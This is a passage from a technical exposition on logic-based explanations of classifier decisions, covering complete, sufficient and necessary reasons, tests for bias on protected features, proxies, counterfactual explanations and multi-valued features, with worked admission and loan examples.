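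Darwiche and Hirth's other complaint, that they knew of no bound on the algorithm's running time, is harder to answer. Both methods use μ ∧ ν, the "and" of a feature's two branches. The 2018 recursion computes a new OBDD for it, then splits that OBDD on the next feature and repeats, and the diagrams can grow at each step. Consensus just adds one and-gate on top of two existing circuits, so it takes linear time.

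### The complete reason by quantification

A year after the reason circuits, Darwiche and Marquis showed that consensus and filtering carry out a more general logical operation, which they named universal literal quantification. For a formula Δ and a literal x, they define it as

∀x·Δ = (Δ|x) ∧ (x ∨ Δ|¬x)

where Δ|x is again Δ conditioned on x. This is the selection that led to Greg's complete reason in the previous section, but for a single literal. It removes the instances that are positive only thanks to ¬x and keeps the other positive ones.

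George Boole used an older operation, (Δ|x) ∧ (Δ|¬x), in 1854. It keeps only the instances whose decision doesn't depend on the feature. The new operation takes one literal at a time, either x or ¬x, and applying it to both gives Boole's operation.

In the running example, Δ|Z is X and Δ|¬Z is Y, so

∀Z·Δ = X ∧ (Z ∨ Y)

This is the same formula that consensus and filtering gave. The operation has removed only one of the four positive instances, the one with X negative, Y positive and Z negative, which would be classified as negative if Z were positive. Quantifying X and Y as well doesn't change the formula. Darwiche and Marquis prove that for any yes/no classifier, quantifying all of an instance's literals, in any order, from the formula for its class gives the complete reason.

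This is easy to do by hand on a CNF. Quantification distributes over "and", so we can treat each clause separately, and quantifying x from a clause deletes ¬x from it. To get a complete reason, we therefore delete every literal that the instance doesn't have. C1 = E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) is already a CNF. Greg has a poor GPA, so we delete G and get E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). Susan is a first-time applicant without work experience, so we delete ¬F and W and get E ∧ G.

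The college with the fifth feature R (from a rich hometown) has a longer formula, which Darwiche and Marquis write as the CNF

(E ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ R) ∧ (E ∨ W) ∧ (F ∨ R) ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

April has every feature except R, so we delete R and ¬F. The remaining clauses simplify to E ∧ F ∧ (G ∨ W), which is her complete reason. Robin has all five features, so we delete only ¬F. Each of Robin's sufficient reasons, such as {G, R, W}, is then a minimal set of features that includes at least one from every clause. Listing these sets is the minimal-transversal problem again, and an algorithm by Gurvich and Khachiyan does it in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

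The same method works for a group of instances, except that we also delete both literals of any feature whose value the group doesn't fix. This college rejects everyone who failed the exam (¬E), has applied before (¬F) and doesn't come from a rich hometown (¬R), whatever their GPA and work experience. Deleting literals from a CNF for the rejected applicants gives (¬E ∨ ¬F) ∧ ¬R as the complete reason. Not coming from a rich hometown is therefore necessary for the group's rejection, and so is having either failed the exam or applied before.

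The operation can also select instances without starting from a particular one. Darwiche and Marquis describe a lender that uses four features: D (defaulted on an earlier loan), G (has a guarantor), H (owns a home) and I (has a high income). It approves applicants who satisfy

(H ∨ I) ∧ (¬D ∨ G) ∧ (¬D ∨ I)

To find everyone who gets a loan regardless of home ownership and past defaults, we delete all the literals on H and D. This leaves G ∧ I, which describes the applicants with a guarantor and a high income.

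Quantification doesn't always distribute over "or". The formula X ∨ ¬X is true for every instance, and quantifying X from it gives 1. If we quantify X from each part separately, we get X and 0, so the result is X instead of 1. We made the same mistake when we filtered (Z ∧ X) ∨ (¬Z ∧ Y) without consensus.

The mistake can't happen if the parts of the "or" share no features. Or-decomposable circuits meet this condition at every or-gate, and Darwiche singles out this form because complete reasons take only linear time to compute from it. We just replace every literal that the instance doesn't have with 0. Decision-DNNF circuits don't qualify as they stand, because both inputs of an or-gate mention the feature on which it branches. But we can rewrite each or-gate:

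(X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν) = (X ∨ ν) ∧ (¬X ∨ μ)

X doesn't occur in μ or ν, so the inputs to each new or-gate share no variables, as required. If the instance contains X, replacing ¬X with 0 gives (X ∨ ν) ∧ μ, the same result as consensus and filtering. Darwiche and Marquis remark that the 2020 algorithm was already quantifying literals before anyone had defined the operation.

A similar rewriting works for sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), the form into which Shi and colleagues compiled their digit-recognizing neural network. Some functions have much smaller SDDs than Decision-DNNF circuits, and others have much smaller Decision-DNNF circuits than SDDs, so it helps that the method covers both.

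CNFs have the same problem with negative decisions as Decision-DNNF circuits. The classifier with 20 pairs of features needs 20 clauses for its positive instances. Its negative instances are those in which both features of some pair are negative, and a CNF for them over the same features needs 2^20 clauses, one for each way of picking one feature from every pair. Deleting literals from the 20-clause CNF would immediately explain any positive decision, but for a negative decision it would be better to start from an OBDD, which needs only 40 tests and is easy to negate.

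## Can the reasons for a decision reveal bias?

Darwiche and Hirth define bias in terms of protected features, which the user has to list. A decision is biased if changing only protected features could change it. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

One of their examples is a college that admits applicants who satisfy

C3 = (G ∧ E) ∨ (G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R)

where M is being male and the other letters mean the same as before. M and R (a rich hometown) are protected. Bob has a good GPA, failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The college admits him, and his sufficient reasons are G ∧ M and G ∧ R. He would still get in if only his gender or only his hometown were different, but not if both were. The decision is therefore biased, and testing one protected feature at a time would not have shown it.

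### Two theorems

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature:

- Suppose some sufficient reason contains no protected feature. Changing protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same and is unbiased.
- Suppose the decision is unbiased. The instance's unprotected values then guarantee it on their own. Deleting the unnecessary ones leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

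The reasons don't have to share a protected feature, as Bob's case shows.

Their second theorem is that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. One direction follows from the first theorem, since a biased decision has such a reason. For the other direction, we remove the protected features from a sufficient reason that contains them. A sufficient reason is minimal, so what remains no longer guarantees the decision, and some instance satisfies it but gets a different decision. If we give that instance the protected values we removed, it satisfies the whole reason and gets the original decision. Changing only protected features has changed the decision, so the classifier is biased.

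The decision we started from may itself be unbiased. One person's explanation can therefore prove that the classifier would treat somebody else unfairly.

### Scott, Robin and April

Darwiche and Hirth's case study uses the five-feature college classifier from earlier, with R protected:

Δ = [E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))] ∨ [G ∧ R ∧ W]

The college admits Scott, Robin and April, who all passed the exam and have a good GPA and work experience.

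| Applicant | First-time applicant? | Rich hometown? | Sufficient reasons | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | no | yes | E∧G∧R, E∧W∧R, E∧¬F∧R, G∧W∧R | yes |
| Robin | yes | yes | E∧F∧G, E∧F∧W, E∧G∧R, E∧W∧R, G∧W∧R | no |
| April | yes | no | E∧F∧G, E∧F∧W | no |

All of Scott's reasons contain R. Scott is a repeat applicant, and the college rejects every repeat applicant without a rich hometown, so it would reject him if his hometown were not rich.

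Robin's admission is unbiased because two of the five reasons don't include R, coming from a rich hometown. But the classifier is biased, because the other three do. For example, E ∧ G ∧ R is no longer sufficient without R, because the college rejects repeat applicants who passed the exam and have a good GPA but don't come from a rich hometown. If such an applicant has work experience, they differ only in hometown from Scott, whom the college admits.

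April's reasons reveal nothing about hometowns, although the same biased classifier produced them. To see how often this happens, we can work through all 32 possible applicants:

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decision | 6 | 6 |
| Unbiased decision, but some reason mentions hometown | 3 | 7 |
| Unbiased decision, and no reason mentions hometown | 3 | 7 |

The ten decisions in the last row are the admissions of people without a rich hometown and the rejections of people with one. A rich hometown can only help under this classifier, so it is never part of a reason for rejection, and its absence is never part of a reason for admission. Someone who inspected only these ten decisions would miss the bias.

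### Testing for bias

By the first theorem, the linear-time check from the previous section, with protected literals set to 0 and all others to 1, is a test for a biased decision. Scott's complete reason is

R ∧ (E ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ W) ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

which becomes 0 when R is 0. Robin's is

(E ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ R) ∧ (E ∨ W) ∧ (F ∨ R) ∧ (G ∨ W)

which is still 1, because the unprotected values are enough.

We can look for classifier bias in one complete reason by comparing the formula with R set to 1 and with R set to 0. Robin's becomes (E ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ W) ∧ (G ∨ W) when R is 1 and E ∧ F ∧ (G ∨ W) when R is 0. These formulas differ, so at least one sufficient reason contains R and the classifier is biased. Checking whether R occurs in the reason circuit isn't enough. April's circuit contains a literal on R, but none of her sufficient reasons do.

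Anyone who has the whole classifier can check for bias more directly. Darwiche and Marquis use quantification to build one formula for all six biased admissions, which an auditor can query. For example, adding the condition ¬E shows that any of these applicants who failed the exam must have a good GPA and work experience. If the classifier is an OBDD with no redundant tests, it is biased exactly when the diagram tests a protected feature. The second theorem is therefore most useful to someone who sees explanations but not the classifier.

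### Is an unbiased decision fair?

In *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues describe a bank that refuses loans to all women and to anyone who is unemployed. When the bank refuses an unemployed woman, it can say that it would have refused an unemployed man too, but she can reply that being a woman was enough for the refusal.

Under Darwiche and Hirth's definition, the decision is unbiased and only the classifier is biased. Ignatiev and colleagues instead call a decision existentially fair if at least one of its sufficient reasons is free of protected features, and universally fair if all of them are. The refusal and Robin's admission are both existentially fair but not universally fair.

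It seems misleading to tell this woman only that the decision was unbiased. A man in her position would have received the same decision, but the statement leaves out a rule that would have excluded her even if she had a job. The distinction disappears for a whole classifier without constraints on its features. If every decision is existentially fair, the classifier is unbiased, so by the second theorem no sufficient reason for any decision contains a protected feature.

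### Proxies

A more serious problem is that the definition covers only features the user lists as protected. Suppose the college stops asking about hometowns and replaces R in its formula with whether the applicant's postcode is in a wealthy area. If the people with such postcodes are exactly those from rich hometowns, the college makes the same decisions about the same people as before. Yet these decisions are no longer biased under the definition, because the classifier has no protected feature.

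Deleting the protected features from any classifier has this effect. Researchers call the resulting standard "fairness through unawareness", and *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) notes that it rules out direct bias but not indirect bias through related features.

The user can protect the postcode as well, and Darwiche and Hirth include zip codes among their examples of protected features. But a sufficient reason doesn't identify proxies, so the user has to find them.

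Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, try to detect proxies from explanations. They add background knowledge about which combinations of features occur. An explanation then counts as a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but applies only to people who share one value of it. In their example, a classifier for German credit data rates a man named Yahya as a good risk. The explanation omits his gender but includes the facts that he is single and wants a car loan. The dataset contains no single women who want car loans, so the explanation applies only to men.

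This example also shows that the method can treat a gap in the data as knowledge. Single women do buy cars, but the dataset covers only 1,000 people. An explanation with many literals fits few of them, and those few may all be men by chance. The method can also miss ordinary proxies, because the definition requires a guarantee and most postcodes only make a certain ethnicity or income more likely.

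### Combinations that never occur

To test for bias, we change the protected features and keep everything else fixed, which can produce a combination of features that no real person could have. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, show that this can cause the test to miss bias or to find it where there is none.

In one of their examples, a free training course is open to anyone who is neither employed nor on maternity leave, and maternity leave is a protected feature. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, so the rule in effect accepts everyone who is unemployed and rejects everyone else. If this constraint is ignored, accepting an unemployed person looks biased, because the decision would change if that person were on maternity leave.

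In another example, an adoption agency considers whether a child is the same race as each of two prospective parents, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the last feature is protected. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does but they match each other. When all three are the same race, the approval looks unbiased because the two matches with the child are sufficient for it. But parents who both match the child must also match each other, so in practice the agency approves a couple if and only if they are the same race.

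Cooper and Bousdira's remedy is to define explanations over possible instances only. Another option is to change related features together. For instance, when *Fairness Invariants* (2026) compares a man with a hypothetical woman, it also changes "husband" to "wife".

### Causal and statistical definitions

Causal definitions of fairness offer a way to choose which features to protect. They use a graph with an arrow from each feature to those it influences. The best-known version, the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, checks whether the decision would change if the same person had a different protected value and the effects spread along the arrows. Cooper and Bousdira give a purely logical version, in which a classifier may depend only on features that can't be reached by following arrows from a protected feature. If hometown is protected and influences postcode, the college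 can't use postcodes.

This rule may exclude too much. A rich hometown probably also improves exam results and grades, and a college that can't use either has little else to base its decisions on. Some causal definitions therefore allow influences that pass through features regarded as legitimate, but someone still has to decide which features those are.

Statistical definitions of bias compare groups, for example by their admission rates. They can give different results from Darwiche and Hirth's definition, in both directions. In the postcode example, no decision is biased by their definition, but if all combinations of the other four features are equally common in both groups, the college admits 9/16 of applicants from rich hometowns and 3/16 of the rest. Now suppose another college admits the applicants from rich hometowns who failed the exam and the other applicants who passed it. If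 half of each group passes, the admission rates are equal, although every decision depends on hometown.

Statistical measures of fairness also depend on who applies. *Justicia*, a framework for formally verifying these measures, needs a probability distribution over the data, while Darwiche and Hirth's definition of a biased decision needs only the classifier.

Ignatiev and colleagues defend a similar definition for datasets. They call a dataset biased if two people in it have the same unprotected features but differ on a protected feature and on the outcome. They prove that this is the only non-trivial criterion that meets several conditions, such as not depending on how the features are coded. This result depends heavily on the condition that two examples must be enough to prove bias, which excludes statistical measures from the start. They also prove that irrelevant features can prevent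 the criterion from detecting bias. If a bank's dataset includes account numbers, no two customers have the same unprotected features, so the dataset counts as unbiased.

### Audits of trained classifiers

The larger audits test the definition of bias directly, without computing sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on four datasets about reoffending, income, credit risk and firefighter promotions. They then used a logic solver to search for two instances that differ only on protected features but get different predictions. The solver found such a pair in 108 of 110 tests. The average test took between 0.4 and 87 seconds, depending on the dataset.

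All the firefighter models were unfair with respect to race, even though their dataset passes the check for dataset bias. The training algorithm could have fitted the data equally well without using race. The credit dataset also passes, but this probably means little, because it uses 1,073 yes/no features to describe 1,000 people.

A classifier can fail such a test because of a single pair of instances, even if nobody like them ever applies. In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the input space is affected. They trained random forests on three datasets and located every region where changing a person's sex might change the prediction. The table gives upper bounds on the share of biased decisions, both for real people whose data was not used in training and for 100,000 random combinations of features.

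| Dataset | Forest | Real people | Random combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5 trees, depth 5 | 0.3% | 34.8% |
| Adult (income) | 13 trees, depth 6 | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| German (credit) | 5 trees, depth 5 | 23.0% | 34.9% |
| German (credit) | 13 trees, depth 6 | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Health | 5 trees, depth 5 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Health | 13 trees, depth 6 | 2.0% | 25.9% |

The smaller income and credit forests may each be biased on about 35% of random combinations. Among real people, though, the decisions that may be biased number at most about 27 of some 9,000 for the income forest and 46 of 200 for the credit forest. Simply calling a classifier biased doesn't distinguish between these cases.

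Calzavara and colleagues also produce short conditions under which sex can't affect the prediction. These resemble sufficient reasons, except that they guarantee an unbiased decision rather than a particular decision. For 16 of the 18 forests, conditions with few parts covered everyone in both samples whom the full analysis had cleared.

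## What would have to change for the decision to change?

From a sufficient reason, a rejected applicant learns which facts were enough for the rejection, but not how to get in. Take the applicant from the first section who failed the exam, is applying for the first time, has a poor GPA and has no work experience. C1 rejects them, and the complete reason is ¬E ∨ (F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W). We can rewrite this as an "and" of clauses:

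(¬E ∨ F) ∧ (¬E ∨ ¬G) ∧ (¬E ∨ ¬W)

The applicant can get in by making any one of these clauses false, which means passing the exam and also either applying a second time, improving their GPA or getting some work experience.

An implicate of a formula is a clause that follows from it, and a prime implicate is one that no longer follows if we drop any of its literals. The three clauses above are the prime implicates of the complete reason. Darwiche and Ji call such prime implicates the necessary reasons for the decision. Every literal in a necessary reason belongs to the instance, so to violate the reason we have to change the value of every feature in it.

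In the older sense of "necessary reason", which Darwiche and Hirth used in 2020, Susan's necessary reason for admission is E ∧ G, her only sufficient reason. In the newer sense she has two necessary reasons, E and G, because a necessary reason with a single literal is the same as a necessary characteristic.

### Luna's reasons

Darwiche and Ji's example is Luna, who applies to the college from the case study on bias and has the same features as Scott: E, ¬F, G, W and R. Her complete reason for admission is therefore the same as his:

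R ∧ (E ∨ G) ∧ (E ∨ W) ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

No clause here contains another, and no feature appears both positively and negatively, so these four clauses are all the necessary reasons. Luna would be rejected if she

- didn't come from a rich hometown,
- had failed the exam and had a poor GPA,
- had failed the exam and had no work experience, or
- were a first-time applicant with a poor GPA and no work experience.

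Each change is minimal. If Luna had failed the exam but kept everything else, for instance, she would still get in.

Her four sufficient reasons are also the same as Scott's. The table shows which literals each of them shares with each necessary reason.

| | E ∧ G ∧ R | E ∧ W ∧ R | E ∧ ¬F ∧ R | G ∧ W ∧ R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | R | R | R |
| E ∨ G | E, G | E | E | G |
| E ∨ W | E | E, W | E | W |
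| ¬F ∨ G ∨ W | G | W | ¬F | G, W |

No cell is empty, so every necessary reason shares a literal with, or "hits", every sufficient reason. The necessary reasons are exactly the minimal sets of literals that hit every sufficient reason. R alone hits them all. A set that contains E but not R must also contain G or W to hit the sufficient reason in the last column. A set with neither R nor E must contain G, W and ¬F.

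The sufficient reasons can also be derived from the necessary ones. A set that hits every necessary reason must contain R. If it also contains E, it needs one more literal from the last row, which gives three of the sufficient reasons. If it doesn't contain E, it needs both G and W, which gives the fourth.

### Why the two families determine each other

This relationship, called minimal hitting-set duality, holds for every decision. The complete reason is the "or" of the sufficient reasons, so it implies a clause exactly when each sufficient reason does. A sufficient reason implies a clause made of the instance's literals only if the two share a literal. The necessary reasons are the clauses of this kind that share a literal with every sufficient reason and would no longer do so if any one of their literals were removed. In the other direction, the complete reason is also the "and" of the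 necessary reasons, so a term implies it exactly when the term shares a literal with each of them.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues had already proved the duality for what they call contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of the instance's literals without which the remaining literals don't guarantee the decision. Darwiche and Ji showed that these are the necessary reasons. The remaining literals guarantee the decision exactly when they contain a sufficient reason, so the removed set must include at least one literal from every sufficient reason.

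Ignatiev and colleagues' proof relies on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis. They combine the instance with the claim that the classifier gives it some other class, and the two contradict each other. A sufficient reason is a minimal part of the instance that contradicts the claim. A contrastive explanation is a minimal part of the instance that we can delete to remove the contradiction. Results by Reiter and others connect sufficient reasons to contrastive explanations, and existing programs for repairing contradictory formulas can list both.

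The duality also implies that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out. Neither of the sufficient reasons for C1 admitting Greg includes his poor GPA, so no minimal change that gets him rejected involves his GPA.

A decision can have far more sufficient reasons than necessary ones, or far fewer. When all 40 features are positive in the earlier classifier with 20 pairs, the decision has more than a million sufficient reasons but only 20 necessary ones, the pairs themselves. When all 40 are negative, it has only 20 sufficient reasons, because any negative pair is enough for a "no", but more than a million necessary ones, because there are that many minimal ways to get a "yes".

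The numbers of contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons were closer in Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments with boosted trees on six datasets. On the German credit data, a decision had an average of 66.8 contrastive explanations and 59.2 sufficient reasons. The contrastive explanations were about half as long, with 3.6 features compared with 7.5 for the sufficient reasons.

Short contrastive explanations can also show what a classifier has learned. Ignatiev and colleagues trained one to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes. For one real image of a 6, changing one pixel near the edge changed the classifier's answer. The program that made the fakes sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, which are rare in real images, and the classifier had learned this difference.

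### What a violation guarantees

If all the features in a necessary reason are yes/no features, there is only one way to violate it, and doing so changes the decision as long as the other features stay the same. For example, Luna would be rejected if she didn't come from a rich hometown. But if she were also a first-time applicant, she would have the same features as April, whom the college admits.

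Darwiche and Ji prove a weaker result for violations in general. After a violation, the decision either changes or stays the same for a different reason, meaning that the values the two instances share don't guarantee that decision. April and Luna share E, G and W, which are not enough for admission.

With more than two values per feature, this can happen even if nothing else changes. In another of Darwiche and Ji's examples, a college rejects an applicant who has an SAT score below 1450 and a medium GPA, and who failed the essay and the interview. There are three necessary reasons:

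- Interview = fail
- SAT < 1450 or Essay = fail
- GPA = medium or Essay = fail

The first two can each be violated in only one way, and that gets the applicant in. The last can be violated by passing the essay and either raising the GPA to high, which gets the applicant in, or lowering it to low, which doesn't. In such cases, we know only that at least one violation changes the decision. A *general* necessary reason avoids this problem by specifying which new values work.

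*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) provides a stronger guarantee in a different way. Its conjunctive counterfactual explanations specify which features change, their new values, and which other features must stay the same. Every instance that meets these conditions gets a different decision. To find such an explanation, we can take a contrastive explanation, change its features to values that alter the decision, and compute a sufficient reason for the new decision.

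If we change Luna's R to ¬R, she is rejected, and the only sufficient reason for the rejection is ¬F ∧ ¬R. So as a repeat applicant without a rich hometown, Luna would be rejected whatever her exam result, GPA and work experience. This explains why April is an exception.

A sufficient reason for the new decision always includes every changed value. If it left one out, we could restore that feature's old value and still have a different decision, so the change would not have been minimal.

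### Choosing the new class

When there are more than two classes, a person usually wants a particular outcome, not just a different one. Darwiche gives the example of a lender that can approve a large loan, approve a small loan or decline. For an applicant who was offered a small loan, violating a necessary reason might lead to a large loan or to no loan.

To find out how the applicant could get a large loan, we can merge the classes they don't want, "small loan" and "declined". The applicant's current decision then becomes "not a large loan", and the necessary reasons for it identify the minimal changes that can lead to a large loan. Ignatiev and colleagues call these *targeted* contrastive explanations, whereas *basic* ones accept any other class.

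Darwiche and Ji illustrate the difference with a small decision tree that has two yes/no features and three classes. The instance is in class 2. Flipping the first feature moves it to class 1 and flipping the second moves it to class 3, so the decision has two necessary reasons. If the target is class 3, only the reason involving the second feature remains.

Ignatiev and colleagues note that their duality theorem applies only to basic explanations. A targeted explanation for a large loan need not be a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons for "small loan". But it is a basic explanation for the merged classifier, so the duality holds if we use the sufficient reasons for "not a large loan" instead.

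### Nearest counterfactuals

Many researchers define a counterfactual explanation as the most similar instance that gets a different decision. Audemard, Koriche and Marquis studied such explanations for compiled classifiers in *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (2020). They measured similarity by the number of features on which two instances differ. Darwiche and Ji point out that, with yes/no features, these nearest counterfactuals match the shortest necessary reasons one for one. Flipping all the features in one of those reasons gives the corresponding counterfactual.

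Luna has only one nearest counterfactual, the same applicant without a rich hometown. The other three necessary reasons require two or three changes, so a method that finds only the nearest instance would miss them. This could be a serious problem for someone who wants to change a decision, since the smallest change may involve a feature they can't control.

The rejected applicant at the start of this section has three nearest counterfactuals, each with two changes. Joining them with "or" gives

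(E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ G) ∨ (E ∧ W)

This is what Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva call a closest-world counterfactual explanation. It follows a theory by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds if, among the possible worlds where A is true, B is true in all those closest to ours. To compute such an explanation, a program has to find all the shortest contrastive explanations and, for features with several values, every new value that works. This can take a lot of computation, which is one reason Ignatiev and colleagues prefer the conjunctive kind.

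### Counterfactuals from a decision diagram

*A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2022) computes the minimal changes to an instance that would reverse a compiled classifier's decision. For a negative decision, it converts the classifier's OBDD into a CNF with one clause for each path that ends in "no", then adds each literal of the instance as its own clause. The resulting formula is unsatisfiable, so a program looks for minimal sets of instance clauses whose deletion makes it satisfiable, leaving the classifier's clauses intact. For yes/no features, the deleted literals are the necessary reasons. For a positive decision, the program starts from the negated OBDD.

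They tested the method on artificial naive Bayes classifiers and random instances. The table gives averages.

| Features | OBDD nodes | CNF clauses | Time to build the CNF | Explanations per decision | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 64 | 0.03 s | 23 | 0.002 s |
| 16 | 370 | 2,598 | 2.7 s | 101 | 0.02 s |
| 20 | 1,020 | 27,122 | 4 min | 305 | 1.8 s |
| 22 | 2,546 | 123,878 | 7 min | 272 | 9.3 s |
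| 25 | 8,626 | 684,847 | 91 h | 364 | 1.8 min |

The conversion is the bottleneck, because an OBDD can have far more paths than nodes. Each classifier needs it only once, but 91 hours is a lot for 25 features. Boumazouza and colleagues chose this conversion because it adds no new variables, and they wanted explanations that mention only the classifier's features. This seems unnecessary, because a more compact CNF with extra variables for the diagram's nodes would give the same explanations as long as the program can delete only the instance's clauses. The reason circuit also avoids the problem, because we can build it from the OBDD in linear time.

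### What can we ask of a counterfactual explanation?

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, start from nine properties that we might want from a method for explaining how a decision could change. They prove which combinations are possible and sort the methods into five types. They use "necessary" and "sufficient" in their own way:

- A *necessary reason* consists of values that the instance has, and the decision would be different without them.
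- A *sufficient reason* consists of values whose presence would make the decision different. It is a reason *against* the current decision, whereas a sufficient reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense guarantees that decision.

Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
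| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose it is freezing and the friend likes reading, so the decision is the cinema. The next table lists the shortest explanations of each of the five types for this decision.

| Type | Definition | Always exists? | Shortest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | values that every instance in the class has | no | none |
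| Sceptical necessary | values of the instance such that *every* way of changing all of them changes the decision | no | none |
| Global sufficient | values that no instance in the class has together | yes | hot |
| Sceptical sufficient | the same, but using only values that the instance doesn't have | no | hot |
| Credulous sufficient | new values that change the decision if the rest of the instance stays the same | yes | hot; skiing |

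"Skiing" is only a credulous reason because it works on a freezing day but not on a mild one. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual methods, including those that look for the nearest counterfactual, produce credulous sufficient reasons.

One of their impossibility theorems is that no method can always return an explanation that consists of the instance's own values and guarantees a different decision however those values change. For the friend who likes reading, changing only the temperature fails if the day becomes mild, changing only the activity fails if it becomes climbing, and changing both fails if the activity becomes skiing and the day becomes mild. The two requirements conflict only when some feature has more than two values. With yes/no features, Darwiche and Ji's necessary reasons meet both whenever the classifier uses more than one class.

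For other features, Amgoud and Cooper say that minimal necessary reasons like Darwiche and Ji's are "of no use to a human user", because they don't specify which change works. This seems too harsh. In the example, the necessary reasons are "freezing" and "reading", so we learn that changing either feature alone can be enough, and we have only two new values to try for each. The criticism is more convincing for a feature with hundreds of possible values. General necessary reasons address it without contradicting the theorem, because they may contain literals such as "freezing or mild", which are true of the instance but are not among its values.

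## What if features have more than two values?

Most of the classifiers so far have used yes/no features, but features such as age, blood type and body mass index (BMI) have many possible values. Sufficient reasons still exist for such features, but they are often poor explanations because they can refer only to the instance's exact value or interval.

### Cutting numbers into intervals

A decision tree treats all values of a numeric feature between two neighbouring thresholds alike. Darwiche uses a tree that answers "yes" or "no" from a person's age and BMI. It compares age with 18 and 40, and BMI with 25, 27 and 30. Cutting both features at these thresholds leaves 12 combinations:

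| | BMI under 25 | 25 to 27 | 27 to 30 | 30 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 18 | no | no | no | yes |
| 18 to 40 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40 or over | no | yes | yes | yes |

(Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end.)

Real trees can produce many more intervals. Darwiche and Ji learned trees from ten datasets, and the feature with the most values had between 3 and 29, depending on the dataset. Darwiche mentions random forests in which a single feature has thousands of values.

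A tree can also test the same numeric feature several times on one path. Darwiche and Ji's tree for classifying irises checks whether the petal width is at most 0.6, then at most 1.7, and on some paths also at most 1.5. They allow this if each new test divides only the intervals still possible at that point, a condition they call the weak test-once property.

### Why not give each interval its own yes/no feature?

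Giving each interval its own yes/no feature would let us keep using ordinary Boolean tools. But as we saw with random forests, this can distort the prime implicants, because it allows impossible combinations such as a person in two age ranges at once.

Choi and colleagues also tried two encodings that use fewer yes/no features, and both gave wrong prime implicants. One uses thresholds ("at least the second value", "at least the third value" and so on). A term in this encoding can describe only an unbroken range of values, so it can't express a condition such as "the first or third of four values".

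The other encoding represents a value by the position of the last 1 in a string of bits, which gives some values several codes. The same condition then has two prime implicants, although it should have only one. One means just "the third value". The other covers the first value and only one of the third value's two codes, so it doesn't match any set of values.

Darwiche and his co-authors mostly avoid these problems by working in discrete logic, where a feature can have any finite number of values. A literal is then a set of allowed values, such as "blood type A or B". A simple literal allows only one value, or one interval if the feature is numeric.

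### Complete reasons for discrete features

Universal literal quantification, the operation that produces complete reasons, has a discrete form. For a feature X with values x₁, …, xₙ, it is

∀xᵢ·Δ = (Δ|xᵢ) ∧ ⋀ⱼ≠ᵢ (xᵢ ∨ Δ|xⱼ)

where the large ∧ joins one part for every value other than xᵢ. An instance in the class survives this operation if it has the value xᵢ, or if it would stay in the class whatever value X had. Quantifying all the instance's values gives the complete reason, as it does for yes/no features.

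For decision graphs, which include decision trees and OBDDs, Darwiche and Ji also give a direct construction that takes linear time. We work upwards from the leaves. A leaf with the instance's class gives 1 and any other leaf gives 0. At each test, we keep the formula for the branch the instance takes, and use "or" to add the instance's own value for the tested feature to the formula for every other branch. We then join the results with "and".

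Suppose the age and BMI tree first asks whether age is at least 40. If not, it asks whether age is at least 18, and in each of the three cases it then compares BMI with one threshold. For a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, whose decision is "yes", the construction gives:

- *BMI at least 25?* The person's branch gives 1. The other gives 0, with the escape "BMI 27 to 30". The result is "BMI 27 to 30".
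- *BMI at least 27?* The result is the same.
- *BMI at least 30?* The person's BMI leads to "no", so the result is 0.
- *Age at least 18?* This test applies only to people under 40, so neither branch contains age 42 and there are no escapes. The "and" of the two previous results is 0.
- *Age at least 40?* The person's branch gives "BMI 27 to 30". The other gives 0, with the escape "age 40 or over".

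The complete reason is therefore

age ≥ 40 ∧ 27 ≤ BMI < 30

which is just the instance itself. Six of the 12 combinations get a "yes", but this formula covers only the one that the person already has. It is also the only sufficient reason. A reader could easily conclude that a BMI of 32 might have led to a "no", which is false.

### General reasons

The information gets lost in cases like that of someone aged 30 with a BMI of 28, who also gets a "yes". Quantifying "age 40 or over" removes this person, because the decision would be "no" at age 10. But age 10 is irrelevant to explaining the decision for the 42-year-old. It should be enough that changing the age from 30 to 42 keeps the decision at "yes".

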